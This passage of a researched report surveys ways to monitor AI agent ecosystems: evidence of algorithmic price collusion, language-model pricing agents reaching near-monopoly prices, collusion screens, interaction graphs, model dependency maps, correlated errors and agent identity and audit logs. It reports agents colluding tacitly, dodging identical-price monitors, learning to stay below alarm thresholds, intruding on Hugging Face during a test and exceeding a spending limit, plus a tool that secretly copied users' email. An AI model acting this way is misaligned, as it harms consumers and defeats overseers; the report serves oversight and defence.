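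The researchers did not know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in behaviour. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary by two of the researchers, lists the four markers: the number of price changes a day, the speed of response to rivals, and the responses to crude oil prices and to local weather. A station counted as an adopter if at least two markers changed abruptly within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017.

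Stations that buy software may differ from the rest, such as by having better managers. The researchers therefore predicted whether a station would adopt the software from the share of its brand's stations that had. They reasoned that head offices may subsidise the software, and that a head office's decision should not depend on how a single station is managed.

On this basis, adoption raised margins by about 15% on average. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% where every station had adopted, compared with markets where none had. Margins did not rise where only some stations had adopted. Lower figures from earlier drafts still circulate. The 2020 working paper, listed under Assad's name, gave 9% overall and 28% where both stations in a two-station market adopted, and Hammond and colleagues repeat those numbers. A later draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021),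 gave 9% and 38%.

The 2021 draft found no significant change in margins at stations with no local rivals. This is evidence against the possibility that better demand forecasts raised margins without affecting competition, because those stations should benefit from better forecasts too. The draft also found that margins began to rise only about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted, which fits software learning from experience. Where both stations in a market had adopted, each became more likely to answer a price cut immediately with a cut of its own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Response speed was one of the markers of adoption, so the method partly guarantees the finding of fast responses, but not the difference between cuts and rises.

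The case for tacit collusion is therefore fairly strong, though indirect. The researchers never observed the software itself, and they say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any petrol brand or software company.

### Experiments with language-model pricing agents

Language models don't need a year of learning to arrive at high prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave each of two simulated firms a pricing agent and told the agent in plain words to maximise long-term profit. After every round, each agent saw both prices and its own sales. The instructions did not mention collusion or retaliation, or that the competitor was a machine, but the agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level.

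Small differences in the wording of the instructions changed how far prices rose. One set of instructions repeated the focus on long-term profit, while another mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. Both led to high prices, but the first led to higher ones and brought profits close to monopoly levels. To find out why, the researchers rewound some sessions and replaced an agent's reasoning with a passage about avoiding a price war, taken from another session. The agent then set substantially higher prices. The latest version of the paper, from August 2026, reports that the main results also hold with GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

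These instructions contain no evidence of a conspiracy. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, add that checking the prompt and the underlying model is not enough, because the rest of the set-up also affects prices. They simulated a market in which two firms sell identical goods and the cheaper one gets every sale, which should push prices down to cost. Agents that read the full price history, including the rival's prices, and set a new price every round kept prices high. When two competing agents instead received a summary of past results and set a spread of prices for the next 25 rounds, prices drifted down towards the competitive level.

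When Bichler and colleagues paired agents that had different set-ups, one agent held its price high while the other learned to sell below it. The first agent sometimes dropped its price briefly to win some sales and then raised it again. Both agents could keep their prices above cost this way, although the prices were neither equal nor steady. A monitor that looked only for identical prices would miss this pattern.

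In the same study, ordinary pricing algorithms that learn only from their own profits took between 100,000 and 10 million rounds to settle near the competitive price. At one price change an hour, 100,000 rounds would take more than 11 years, so high prices in a market full of such algorithms might only mean that the algorithms are still experimenting.

### Price statistics a marketplace could watch

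An online marketplace already holds most of the data that these studies used. Regulators have long used statistical screens, calculations that pick out suspicious markets for closer inspection. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) reviews these methods. Electricity regulators, for instance, look for prices that bunch together, sudden breaks in pricing behaviour, and generators that hold back capacity at the same time. Authorities that buy through tenders look for bidders who seem to take turns winning.

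For sellers that use AI agents, a marketplace could track:

- the margin between price and cost, before and after sellers adopt pricing agents;
- the time rivals take to follow a price cut, compared with the time they take to follow a rise;
- the gaps between sellers' prices, including any repeated cycle of cuts and resets;
- each seller's share of each product, in case the sellers are dividing up the market.

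The margin is the most informative of these measures and often the hardest to get. Petrol has a published wholesale price, but a marketplace may not know what a seller paid for a pair of shoes. It could still compare price changes for products with one seller to those for products with several, as the German study did with petrol stations. If prices rise only where there are rivals, better forecasting is less likely to be the cause.

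A screen can direct an investigation but can't replace one. Suppose sellers are colluding in 20 of a marketplace's 10,000 product categories (again, invented figures). A screen that catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 16 categories with collusion and about 100 without. Roughly six in seven alerts would be false. That might be acceptable if an alert leads to an audit, but not if it leads straight to a penalty.

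### Mapping which agents deal with each other

Prices and totals can't show which agents are working together. For that, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes analysing an interaction graph, in which each agent is a point and each exchange between two agents is a line. The lines can represent messages, payments or delegated tasks, and can be weighted by how often or how much the agents exchange.

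These researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, are mainly concerned about what they call patchwork AGI (artificial general intelligence), a group of specialised agents that together reach general human-level ability although no member has it. A monitor would look for a cluster of agents whose connections become dense and stable, and check whether the group has begun to solve tasks that its members could not solve alone. A sudden jump in ability would be more worrying if the group was also accumulating resources. The same map could help find collusion, for example when payments travel in a circle or supposedly independent sellers move prices together.

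If 1,000 agents choose their contacts at random, a group of 20 will send about 2% of its messages to its own members. A group that sends 40% to itself is far denser than random contact would produce, but it may be one company's accounts department working as its owner intended. The graph is more informative when the monitor knows who owns the agents and how the group behaved before. In a test where every agent is supposed to work alone, as in the Hugging Face case, the expected number of connections is zero, so even one is worth investigating.

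Tomašev and colleagues have not tested the proposal, and they point out several difficulties. Methods for finding clusters come from the study of human social networks, but agents can copy themselves, disappear and restart, or create helpers. Agents may also learn to stay just below any fixed alarm threshold, so the researchers want monitors to keep some of their measures secret and vary them, much as financial auditors do. The researchers also assume a controlled marketplace that records every transaction. On the open internet, nobody can see every connection between agents, and a partial map could miss the few that join two clusters.

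### Separating interaction from coincidence

Most of the evidence about language-model agents comes from simulations and may not all apply elsewhere. Fish and colleagues' main experiment had two sellers, while an online marketplace may have hundreds, and collusion is generally easier among a few firms that interact repeatedly. Some work is even further from field data. For example, *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) identifies risks by constructing scenarios about smart electricity grids and social welfare. Such scenarios can help researchers choose what to measure, but they don't show how often those risks occur.

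The sceptic can add that agents may behave alike for harmless reasons. Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues are worried about collective risks, but in *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) they accept the underlying point that a statistic about the whole group does not identify the interactions that produced it. They propose building up group behaviour from simple interactions in controlled experiments, to learn which conditions are sufficient to cause it. Such experiments would establish what could have happened in a live system, but finding out what did happen requires field data, and the data needed depend on the pattern.

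| Pattern | Possible innocent cause | Field data that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Failures concentrate in one pair of systems | That pair gets harder tasks | Results for tasks of similar difficulty, or tasks assigned at random |
| Many agents act at once | Payday, weather or news | The actions of people, and of agents built on other models, on the same days |
| More and more agents adopt a behaviour | A software update | Update times and time-stamped contacts between agents |
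| Margins rise | Higher demand, better forecasts or slow learning | Costs and adoption dates, in markets with one seller and with several |
| A group deals mainly with itself | Ordinary teamwork | Each agent's owner and the group's earlier behaviour |

A marketplace could go further and run an experiment in which it hides rivals' prices from pricing agents in a random half of its product categories, or delays them by a day. If margins then fell in that half but not in the other, demand and costs could not easily explain the difference. The marketplace would also have found a way to lower prices. The experiment would not settle whether anyone had broken the law. According to Clark and Ershov, in most countries a firm that adopts pricing software on its own initiative does not break competition law.

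Field data on language-model pricing may soon be available. Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have recently adopted generative AI pricing tools. They also cite a study in which firms that adopted AI pricing of any kind increased their markups faster than others, though this may be because successful firms are more likely to adopt it.

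Often the most useful missing information is who uses which software. Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to take a census of petrol-pricing software, because rivals that share one program present a different problem from rivals whose separate programs have learned to match each other. Companies have some reason not to volunteer this information. Fish and colleagues quote a law firm that advises clients to publish nothing about their pricing algorithms, in case regulators treat the disclosure as collusion.

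## Mapping shared models, tools and suppliers

The census of petrol-pricing software that Clark and Ershov want would be a simple dependency map, showing which stations rely on the same program. A fuller map would also show what each program is built on, since two products from rival suppliers may run on the same model without their customers knowing.

### How to build a map

Whoever makes the map first lists the AI systems in use, including those built into other software. For each system, they record the model, training data, software packages and tools, with version numbers, and the companies that supply or host them. They then list, for each component, the systems that depend on it directly or indirectly. When a component fails, anyone with the map can trace which systems and people are affected.

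The table below describes an invented town council with four AI systems. Aster and Birch are invented models, and Aster is open-weight.

| System | Model | Where it runs | Tools | People served a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits chatbot | Aster | Cloud host North | None | 4,000 |
| CV screener | Supplier's fine-tuned copy of Aster | Supplier's own servers | Document reader | 300 |
| Permit agent | Birch | Birch's developer | Document reader, email | 900 |
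| Coding assistant | Aster | Cloud host North | Code search | 50 |

If North goes down, the chatbot and the coding assistant stop, which affects 4,050 people a week. The CV screener keeps working because its supplier runs its own copy. A hidden flaw in Aster's parameters could also reach the CV screener, putting 4,350 people at risk, because fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) starts from the parent's parameters. A bad update to the document reader would affect the CV screener and the permit agent, which serve 1,200 people, but only if they had installed that version. Readers can't distinguish these cases on a map that records only "depends on", so each link needs a type, a version and a date.

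Components can have components of their own, so the search has to be repeated for each one. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) describes a search that began with 3,988 language models and followed every reference to a parent model or dataset until nothing new turned up. It ended with 708 datasets.

Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, traced whole chains from dataset to model to application. They began with the 1.92 million models on Hugging Face in August 2025 and kept the 148,729 that at least one user had "liked". They followed each model's declared parents and datasets, then searched GitHub, where developers publish code, for programs that used the models. Searching for names was not enough, because about one in seven of the 194,674 projects that contained a model's name had no code that loaded a model. After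 dropping unpopular projects and incomplete chains, they had 124,278 chains, which contained 28,516 applications and 6,664 models, or about 0.3% of the original 1.92 million.

### What suppliers declare

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components of a program with their versions and licences. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) adds the models, datasets and training details. If a package is faulty, an organisation with good bills of materials can search them instead of asking every team what it has installed.

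Good AI bills of materials (AIBOMs) are hard to get. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used a public tool to generate AIBOMs for 97,940 models, each with more than 100 downloads. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, and the highest was 69. Every AIBOM had the basic fields that identify a model, but only 39% listed a dataset. The tool copies what the publisher wrote and scores only whether each field has an entry, so listing the wrong dataset doesn't lower the score.

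Hugging Face lets publishers name the model they started from, but it neither requires nor checks this, so a model with no declared parent may be original or may have a parent that nobody recorded. Records of training data are often missing too. Jewitt and colleagues examined 152,246 models, made up of the "liked" models and their declared ancestors, and could link only 39,942 (about 26%) to a dataset, even counting datasets listed for an ancestor.

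Records also get thinner with each generation of models. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, found that a derived model's documentation was on average about half as long as its parent's. About 30% of derived models had documentation containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". In a survey reported in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), 40% of model publishers and 45% of model users named undocumented parent models as one of the worst obstacles to tracing lineage. Many also complained that the information was scattered across several platforms.

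A bill of materials describes a product as it was when the bill was written. If the product calls a model over the internet, the model's developer can change what runs behind the same name, and the bill will still look correct. Some suppliers would not appear in a bill. Irregular, the testing company behind many of the summer's incidents, worked for four competing developers but was not a component of any product they sold, so it would not have appeared on a map of their software. A list of their contractors would have shown the connection.

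### Family trees of models

*Ecosystem Graphs* (Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues, 2023) was the first large map of the AI ecosystem, and it was compiled by hand. It recorded 64 datasets, 128 models and 70 applications from 63 organisations, along with 356 dependencies between them, including both technical links and commercial ones such as Microsoft's reliance on OpenAI. Compiling the map by hand was manageable in early 2023, but by 2026 Hugging Face alone held nearly three million public models.

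Laufer and colleagues automated this work for models on Hugging Face. They downloaded the records of 1.86 million models and linked each model to its declared parent. The links cover fine-tuned models, compressed copies, small add-ons known as adapters, and merges of several models. One tree starts with IBM's Granite 3.1 model and contains 146 descendants over five generations. Only 18 of them are direct children, so a check limited to those would have missed most of the family.

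These trees are accurate only if the declarations behind them are, so other researchers try to infer parents from different evidence. The simplest method is to read the documentation. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tests a program that guesses that the parent is the first model named in a derived model's description. It was right for about 54% of the test cases, against 44% for a machine-learning method that used the network of links between models. The benchmark had removed the official field naming the parent, but publishers had often written the name in the text as well.

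When documentation is missing, researchers can look for signs that two models are related by comparing their parameters, if they have them, or their answers. Similar answers suggest a connection but don't show which model came first. The order matters for safety because a parent model's flaws can pass to the models derived from it, while a flaw introduced by fine-tuning doesn't affect the parent.

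*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to infer which of two related models came from the other without seeing their parameters. Training makes a model better at predicting the examples it trained on, and its descendants tend to keep some of that improvement. Suppose a company trains a general model on medical notes and then trains the result on legal letters. The legal model predicts both sets unusually well, but the medical model has improved only on the medical notes. This suggests that the legal model came from the medical one.

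On small test trees, the method identified the right parent 74% of the time, compared with about 17% for random guesses in a tree of seven models. The conditions were favourable, because the researchers had the original training examples, knew every fine-tuning task, and had every model in the tree. Each model had a single parent, so the test did not cover merged models. The method also needs the probabilities that a model assigns to words, which some commercial services do not provide. For now it is better suited to checking a supplier's claim about a particular model than to mapping millions of models.

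### Which tools agents use

An agent depends on its tools as well as its model. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) mapped public tools for the UK AI Security Institute. Many agents connect to tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An MCP server is a small program that offers an agent one or more tools, such as searching a database or sending an email. Stein collected candidate servers from GitHub and from Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, and used a language model to remove entries that were not working servers with clearly defined tools. This left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, published between November 2024 and February 2026.

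Stein then sorted the tools by what they let an agent do. Tools that change something, such as a file or a bank balance, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the 16 months. Software development accounted for 67% of all tools. The number of servers that could make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Stein tracked this growth as part of a project with the Bank of England.

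Servers published by registered companies offered about 5% of the tools but accounted for 45 million of the 78 million downloads. Someone monitoring public use with limited time could therefore cover a good part of it by checking a fairly small number of servers.

Downloads are a rough measure of use. Stein had figures for only 3,854 of the servers, and someone may install a server that no agent ever calls. The count also leaves out private tools and many servers that agents reach over the internet without installing anything. General-purpose tools are a growing problem for this kind of map, because a tool that operates a web browser might be used to book a train or to move money. If agents start to write their own tools as they need them, a list of published tools will become much less useful.

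*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) started from products instead. The researchers chose 30 prominent agents from 95 candidates and looked for 45 facts about each in public documents. Twenty of the 30 supported MCP. Nearly all relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models, and the exceptions came mainly from Chinese developers with their own models. Staufer and colleagues warn that a price rise, an outage or a decline in safety at one model developer could affect many products at once. Nine of the business products let customers choose between model providers, which reduces that risk but means that a map of the product doesn't show which provider each customer uses.

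The Index's compilers found no public information for 227 of its 1,350 entries, and only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments. The Index leaves out specialised agents and those that companies use internally. It also describes the market on 31 December 2025, so it omits Meta's Muse. According to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), this system for agents appeared in September 2026 and quickly passed four million users.

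The methods fail in different ways, so a useful map would combine several:

| Method | How it goes stale | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Bills of materials | A component changes after someone compiles the bill | Parts the supplier didn't list; whatever lies behind a hosted service |
| Public model registry | Publishers don't update their entries | Private models; undeclared parents |
| Inferred lineage | New models appear after the test | Merged models; models that return too little information |
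| Scan of public tools | A tool changes after the scan | Private tools; what agents do with general-purpose ones |
| Index of products | Suppliers switch models or launch new products | Internal agents; anything undisclosed |

### The postmark-mcp compromise

A tool compromised in September 2025 shows why version numbers matter. The package, postmark-mcp, let agents send email through Postmark, a commercial email service. An outside developer, not Postmark, had published it on npm, a public library of software packages. The first fifteen versions worked as described, but the sixteenth also secretly sent a copy of every email to an address outside the user's organisation.

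The security company Koi noticed the problem because its software flagged a change in the package's behaviour. Postmark then told customers that it had no connection with the package and advised anyone using it to remove it and change any passwords they had sent by email. The developer deleted the package from npm, but this did not remove the copies that organisations had already installed.

Koi estimated that the package had reached roughly 300 organisations, based on about 1,500 downloads a week and assuming that a fifth were in active use. The true number could be a good deal lower or higher, because the one-fifth is a guess and the same organisation may download a package many times. An organisation that kept a list of its agents' tools and their versions could have checked its own exposure in minutes.

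A map that did not record versions would have been little help. Stein's study recorded each server's tools once and did not follow later changes, which is reasonable for measuring trends but would not catch a trusted tool that became malicious. The risk extends beyond npm. In February 2026 Matthias Bastian reported in *The Decoder* that malicious "skills", or add-ons, were spreading malware through the agent OpenClaw.

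### Measuring failures that coincide

Errors that models have in common are harder to see than a compromise, which is usually recognisable as a failure once someone finds it. Models derived from the same parent model, or trained on much the same text, tend to have the same blind spots. If an organisation asks three such models to check a document and all three approve it, they may all have missed the same mistake. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* points out that this looks exactly like successful checking, and suggests treating unanimous answers to unfamiliar questions as a possible warning.

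A simple ratio measures how far errors coincide. It divides the observed rate at which all the systems fail on the same case by the rate that independent failures would produce:

Joint-failure ratio = observed rate of failure by all systems ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ)

Here p₁ to pₖ are the systems' individual error rates. A ratio of 1 is consistent with independent errors, and a higher ratio means the errors cluster on the same cases.

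Suppose three employers' screening systems each wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants. If the errors were independent, all three would reject 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of them, or 0.1%. If the observed figure is 4%, the ratio of observed to expected rejections is 40. Among 10,000 qualified applicants, all three reject 400 instead of 10. Each employer's own error rate is still 10%, so none of them would notice the overlap.

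The ratio's upper limit depends on the error rates. In this example it can't exceed 100, because the three systems can't jointly reject more than 10%. If each system wrongly rejected 30%, the expected joint rejection rate under independence would be 2.7%, and the ratio could not exceed about 11 even if the systems were identical. A monitor should therefore report the share of people rejected by every system alongside the ratio.

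Bommasani and colleagues proposed this kind of ratio in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022). *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined commercial services that classified text, images and speech. Across 11 datasets, it found some inputs that every available service misclassified. When one service improved, it mostly corrected its errors on inputs that another service already got right, so the number of inputs that every service got wrong hardly fell.

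### Evidence from language models

Language models share errors too, even when they come from different companies. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

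In one study, models from the same company, or with the same basic design, agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even after adjusting for company and design. A buyer who picks the best model from each of two companies may therefore get less variety than expected. The models in the study are now old, so the exact percentages may not hold for current ones.

Shared errors can also point to undeclared dependencies. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer in 99.9% of the cases where both were wrong. They knew of no public statement linking the two. Such a close match does not prove that one model came from the other, but it can help people mapping dependencies decide which companies to ask.

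The researchers also simulated a job market with real CVs. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 firms had chosen at random, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75 to the power of 20) would have got no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so the excess may not all be error.

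This is a general weakness of the joint-failure ratio. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any claim of excess agreement depends on what the researcher assumes independence looks like, and on the models and questions sampled. Hard questions produce shared mistakes without any shared component. In the example of the three employers, suppose that about 16% of qualified applicants have unusual CVs, and that each system independently gets 63% of those wrong and makes no mistakes on the rest. Each system then wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants, and all three reject the same 4%. The ratio is again 40, although the systems have nothing in common except a high error rate on unusual CVs.

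An auditor could test these explanations by sending the same CVs through all three systems, replacing the model in one with an equally accurate model of different origin, and sending the CVs through again. If far fewer applicants then fail all three systems, the shared model was probably responsible. If the number barely changes, the CVs may be hard for any system to assess, or the new model may make the same mistakes as the old one. Human reviewers could help determine which.

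### When sharing is safer

One well-tested component can be better than several weak ones because it makes fewer mistakes, but those mistakes can all fall on the same people. In an invented case, 1,000 qualified people each apply to the same three employers. If the employers use separate systems that each wrongly reject 10% of applicants, independently, there are 300 wrong rejections, but only one person is rejected by all three. If all three use one better system with a 2% error rate, there are only 60 wrong rejections, but they fall on the same 20 people, who get no interviews.

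That comparison assumes that the separate systems are independent. If their errors cluster as in the earlier example, the separate systems shut out 4% of applicants, or 40 people, and the shared system is better on both counts. Employers who choose different products for variety may end up with worse models that still tend to make the same errors.

Philosophers and economists disagree about how bad it is for many organisations to use the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that this makes people more likely to be excluded from every opportunity. But it finds that a mixture of algorithms is better for gathering and using information, provided that the single algorithm is no better than each of those in the mixture. If the single algorithm is better, as in the invented case above, that argument does not show whether a mixture is preferable.

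Sharing a model also had some benefits in Kim and colleagues' simulations. In one version, with 60 applicants and 30 firms that each hired one person, those who found jobs got positions they liked more when every firm used the same model. The highest-ranked applicants could choose among many offers, and the firms they turned down hired someone else. Sending out more applications also gave people less of an advantage. But the firms did worse, because a single randomly chosen model was less likely to find the best applicants. They did best when each used a recent model from one of five AI companies, even though those models' errors were more alike than those of randomly chosen models.

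Sharing also reduces the work of testing. Staufer and colleagues note that if most agents run on a handful of models, evaluators can concentrate on those. A fix to a shared component can also reach every user if somebody knows who has it installed, but with open-weight models, often nobody does. Matias and Zhang argue that such models prevent developers from observing incidents, and want incident reporting to cover the whole chain of companies involved in deployment.

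An employer can protect the people a good shared model wrongly rejects without switching to a worse model. It could send a random sample of rejected applications to human reviewers, who are less likely than a second language model to make the same mistakes. If 2% of qualified applicants are being rejected everywhere, reviewing a few hundred rejections a year might be enough to find out what those applicants have in common.

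## Identifying agents and joining logs across organisations

A dependency map can show which systems share a faulty component, but not which agent placed a particular order or who answers for it. That takes evidence recorded at the time, because the agent may no longer be running when someone asks. Reid and colleagues distinguish causal attribution, which establishes which agent brought about an outcome, from principal attribution, which establishes who authorised it. An investigator can establish one without the other. Hugging Face reconstructed its intruders' actions within hours, but didn't learn that the intruders were OpenAI's agents until nine days after the intrusion began.

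### Model, instance, deployer and principal

An investigator may need to identify the model, the running instance, the deployer and the principal. In the example of the late dishwasher, the shopping company was the deployer, the customer was the principal, and the instance was the copy of the shopping agent that served that customer. The model's name and version show which other deployments may have the same fault. The instance shows which log to read and which process to stop. The deployer usually holds that log, and the principal gave the instructions.

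Most existing identifiers are too coarse to pick out an instance. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines an instance roughly as one user's history of interaction with a system, such as a single chat. Two instances of the same model can behave very differently, for example because one has read a malicious instruction. A model's name doesn't distinguish them, and an access key usually works only at the service that issued it.

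The proposed ID has an identifier, made up of a code for the system and a code for the instance, and a set of attributes. These might include the system's documentation, its past incidents, and links to any instances that it created or that created it. The links would help when an agent hands work to others. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to run telephone scams, and the agent creates helpers through several AI companies. The phone company stores each helper's ID with its calls, and the police follow the links back to the original agent and its user. The police could also trace the helpers' internet addresses, so the ID mainly saves time. A user could break the chain of links by copying text from one session into another by hand.

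An ID is useful as evidence only if nobody can alter it in transit, forge it, or attach a genuine one to a different agent. Digital signatures help prevent forgery because the signer creates them with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check them.

### Recording delegated authority

Agents often act online through their owner's account, so a website can identify only the owner. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this impersonation and recommends replacing it with access tokens that name both the user and the agent.

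*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) describes how to identify an agent and the person who sent it, using the systems that already let people log in to one website through an account at another. The user logs in to an identity provider and registers the agent there. The provider can then vouch for two ID tokens, one for the user and one for the agent. The user signs a third token, which refers to the first two and lists what the agent may do and until when. A shop that receives all three can check that it is dealing with an AI agent, that a particular person sent the agent, and that the person allowed this kind of purchase.

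A shop's software can enforce a limit such as "up to €2,000 from these three suppliers", but not "sensible quantities only". South and colleagues therefore suggest that a language model translate the user's instructions into strict rules, which the user then approves. They also warn that people who get too many approval requests start to approve them without reading them.

Authority is harder to follow when an agent delegates to another agent, which delegates to a third. The usual login standards are designed for cases where a person is present to consent and permission passes only once. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that there is no standard format for a chain of delegation, and that a NIST project describes this as an obstacle to business adoption. Reid and colleagues want each agent in a chain to pass on less authority than it received, and to check that authority again at every important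 action. A check at payment would have stopped the procurement agent described earlier, which closed a deal above the new, lower limit its owner had already set.

### Signing web requests

Websites have long recognised automated visitors by the name a program gives itself, which anyone can copy, or by internet address, which may belong to a cloud company with thousands of customers. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes a replacement. Written by employees of Cloudflare and Google, it is a draft from a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards.

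An agent's provider publishes a public key at a web address. The agent signs each request with the matching private key and includes the address. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature. It can then recognise, limit or block requests signed under that address.

A valid signature shows that someone with a key published at that address signed the covered parts of the request. It does not establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorised the request. The minimum signature ties the request to a website but not to a particular page or to the contents of the message, so someone who intercepts it could reuse it on the same site until it expires. The draft recommends a lifetime of no more than 24 hours. Providers can sign more of the request, and should if a signed order is to be evidence of the quantity ordered.

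The table compares what each mechanism can identify.

| Mechanism | Model | Instance | Deployer | Principal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent ID | Yes | Yes | If the ID lists it | Only if someone adds it |
| Delegation token | If the agent's token lists it | Yes | If the agent's token lists it | Yes |
| Signed web request | No | No | Only a web address | No |

### Adoption so far

Agent IDs are useful only when other parties recognise them, as Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. Some of their other proposals, such as tools that let a company undo its own agent's mistakes, can benefit the company even if nobody else adopts them.

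Signed requests have made the most visible progress. According to *web-bot-auth*, a guide to the protocol, OpenAI signs requests from its web agent Operator, Google is experimenting with signing, and Cloudflare, Amazon and Vercel can check signatures for the websites they serve. Castle's *How to authenticate OpenAI Operator requests using HTTP message signatures* shows that OpenAI's signature covers the page as well as the site. The IETF group planned to submit its specifications by the end of April 2026, but the protocol was still a draft in September.

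Large companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, also sell identity systems for agents. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) reported on Nvidia's in September. These systems are most useful within one company's products. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026) describes the big cloud companies' agent identities as proprietary and considers it an open problem whether an agent created on one platform can prove its identity on another.

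NIST is trying to coordinate this work through its *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, which aims to support industry-led standards, partly by holding meetings and finding gaps in existing standards. Pillsbury, a law firm, reports that NIST also released a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation and invited banks, hospitals and schools to describe their difficulties. A NIST blog series followed, with an August post on why agents need a strong identity foundation and an October post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). This work is still preliminary. In August the intelligence official Doug Cossa said that the US government itself had no unified way to establish agents' identities across agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

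### An order that passes through three firms

In a hypothetical case, a café chain's agent orders 40 cartons of paper cups from a wholesaler. The wholesaler's agent counts in packs, ten to a carton, so it orders "400" from the factory without giving a unit. The factory's agent counts in cartons and sends 400 of them. At €30 a carton, the bill is €12,000 instead of €1,200.

Reid and colleagues describe an audit record that the three firms could share. Its shared identity layer lets anyone check which principal is behind an agent, and its tamper-evident log reveals later changes. Each firm records and signs what its own agents did in a separate segment, so each hand-off should appear twice, once in the sender's segment and once in the receiver's.

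The café chain's segment records an outgoing order for "40 cartons" of cups. The wholesaler's segment records an incoming order for "40 cartons" and an outgoing order for "400". The factory's segment records an incoming order for "400" and a shipment of 400 cartons. The unit is missing from the wholesaler's second entry, and the identifier on that entry shows which instance sent the order.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) shows how to make such a log tamper-evident. Each entry lists the agent, the model, the time, the tool the agent called and a hash of the details it sent to the tool. A hash is a short value computed from data, and any change to the data changes the hash. Each entry also contains the hash of the previous entry, so if someone alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next. A firm could still hide the change by rewriting every later entry,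 unless someone outside the firm holds a recent hash. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) stores such hashes on a blockchain, but the three firms could more simply send each other their latest hash every evening.

Storing hashes instead of the details keeps the firms' business private until there is a dispute. The wholesaler can then produce the original order, and the others can check that it matches the stored hash. A competitor could work out a short message, such as a quantity, by hashing every number from 1 to 1,000 and seeing which one matches. Adding a long random number to each message before hashing prevents this.

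Leaving out any of the three parts makes a different question unanswerable:

| Missing part | What the investigator still has | Question that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Shared identity layer | Unaltered entries, signed with three keys | Whose agent sent "400"? The key might belong to the wholesaler or to an impostor. |
| Tamper-evident log | Signed entries from known firms | Is this the original entry? The wholesaler could change "400" to "400 packs" and sign it again. |
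| Signed segments | Unaltered entries about known agents | Who wrote this entry? The wholesaler could blame the factory or whoever runs the log. |

With all three parts, the investigator can show that the wholesaler's agent sent a number without a unit. That doesn't settle who should pay, because the factory's agent could have queried an unusually large order, and the firms could have agreed on a unit beforehand. Reid and colleagues use the term diffuse causation for harm that arises from several individually reasonable actions, none of them decisive. They recommend assigning responsibility in advance, which here would mean writing it into the contracts.

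### When a signed record is wrong

A signature proves who made a record, but the record can still be false. Suppose faulty software at the wholesaler logs the incoming order as "400 cartons" and signs the entry, while the café chain's signed entry has "40 cartons". Both signatures are valid and the log shows no tampering, but the wholesaler's entry is false.

The firms could settle this if their agents signed the messages as well as the logs. The wholesaler could not then produce an order for 400 cartons signed by the café chain. The café chain could also require a signed receipt that repeats the order. *AUDITA* (2026) traces this approach to PeerReview, an older system in which computers sign all their messages and witnesses check their logs. The witnesses can tie any fault they detect to the computer responsible, and a computer that behaved correctly can always refute a false accusation.

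Signed messages don't verify what happens outside the computers. If the factory's log contains a signed entry for 400 cartons and the café chain received 380, somebody has to check the lorry's paperwork or count the cartons.

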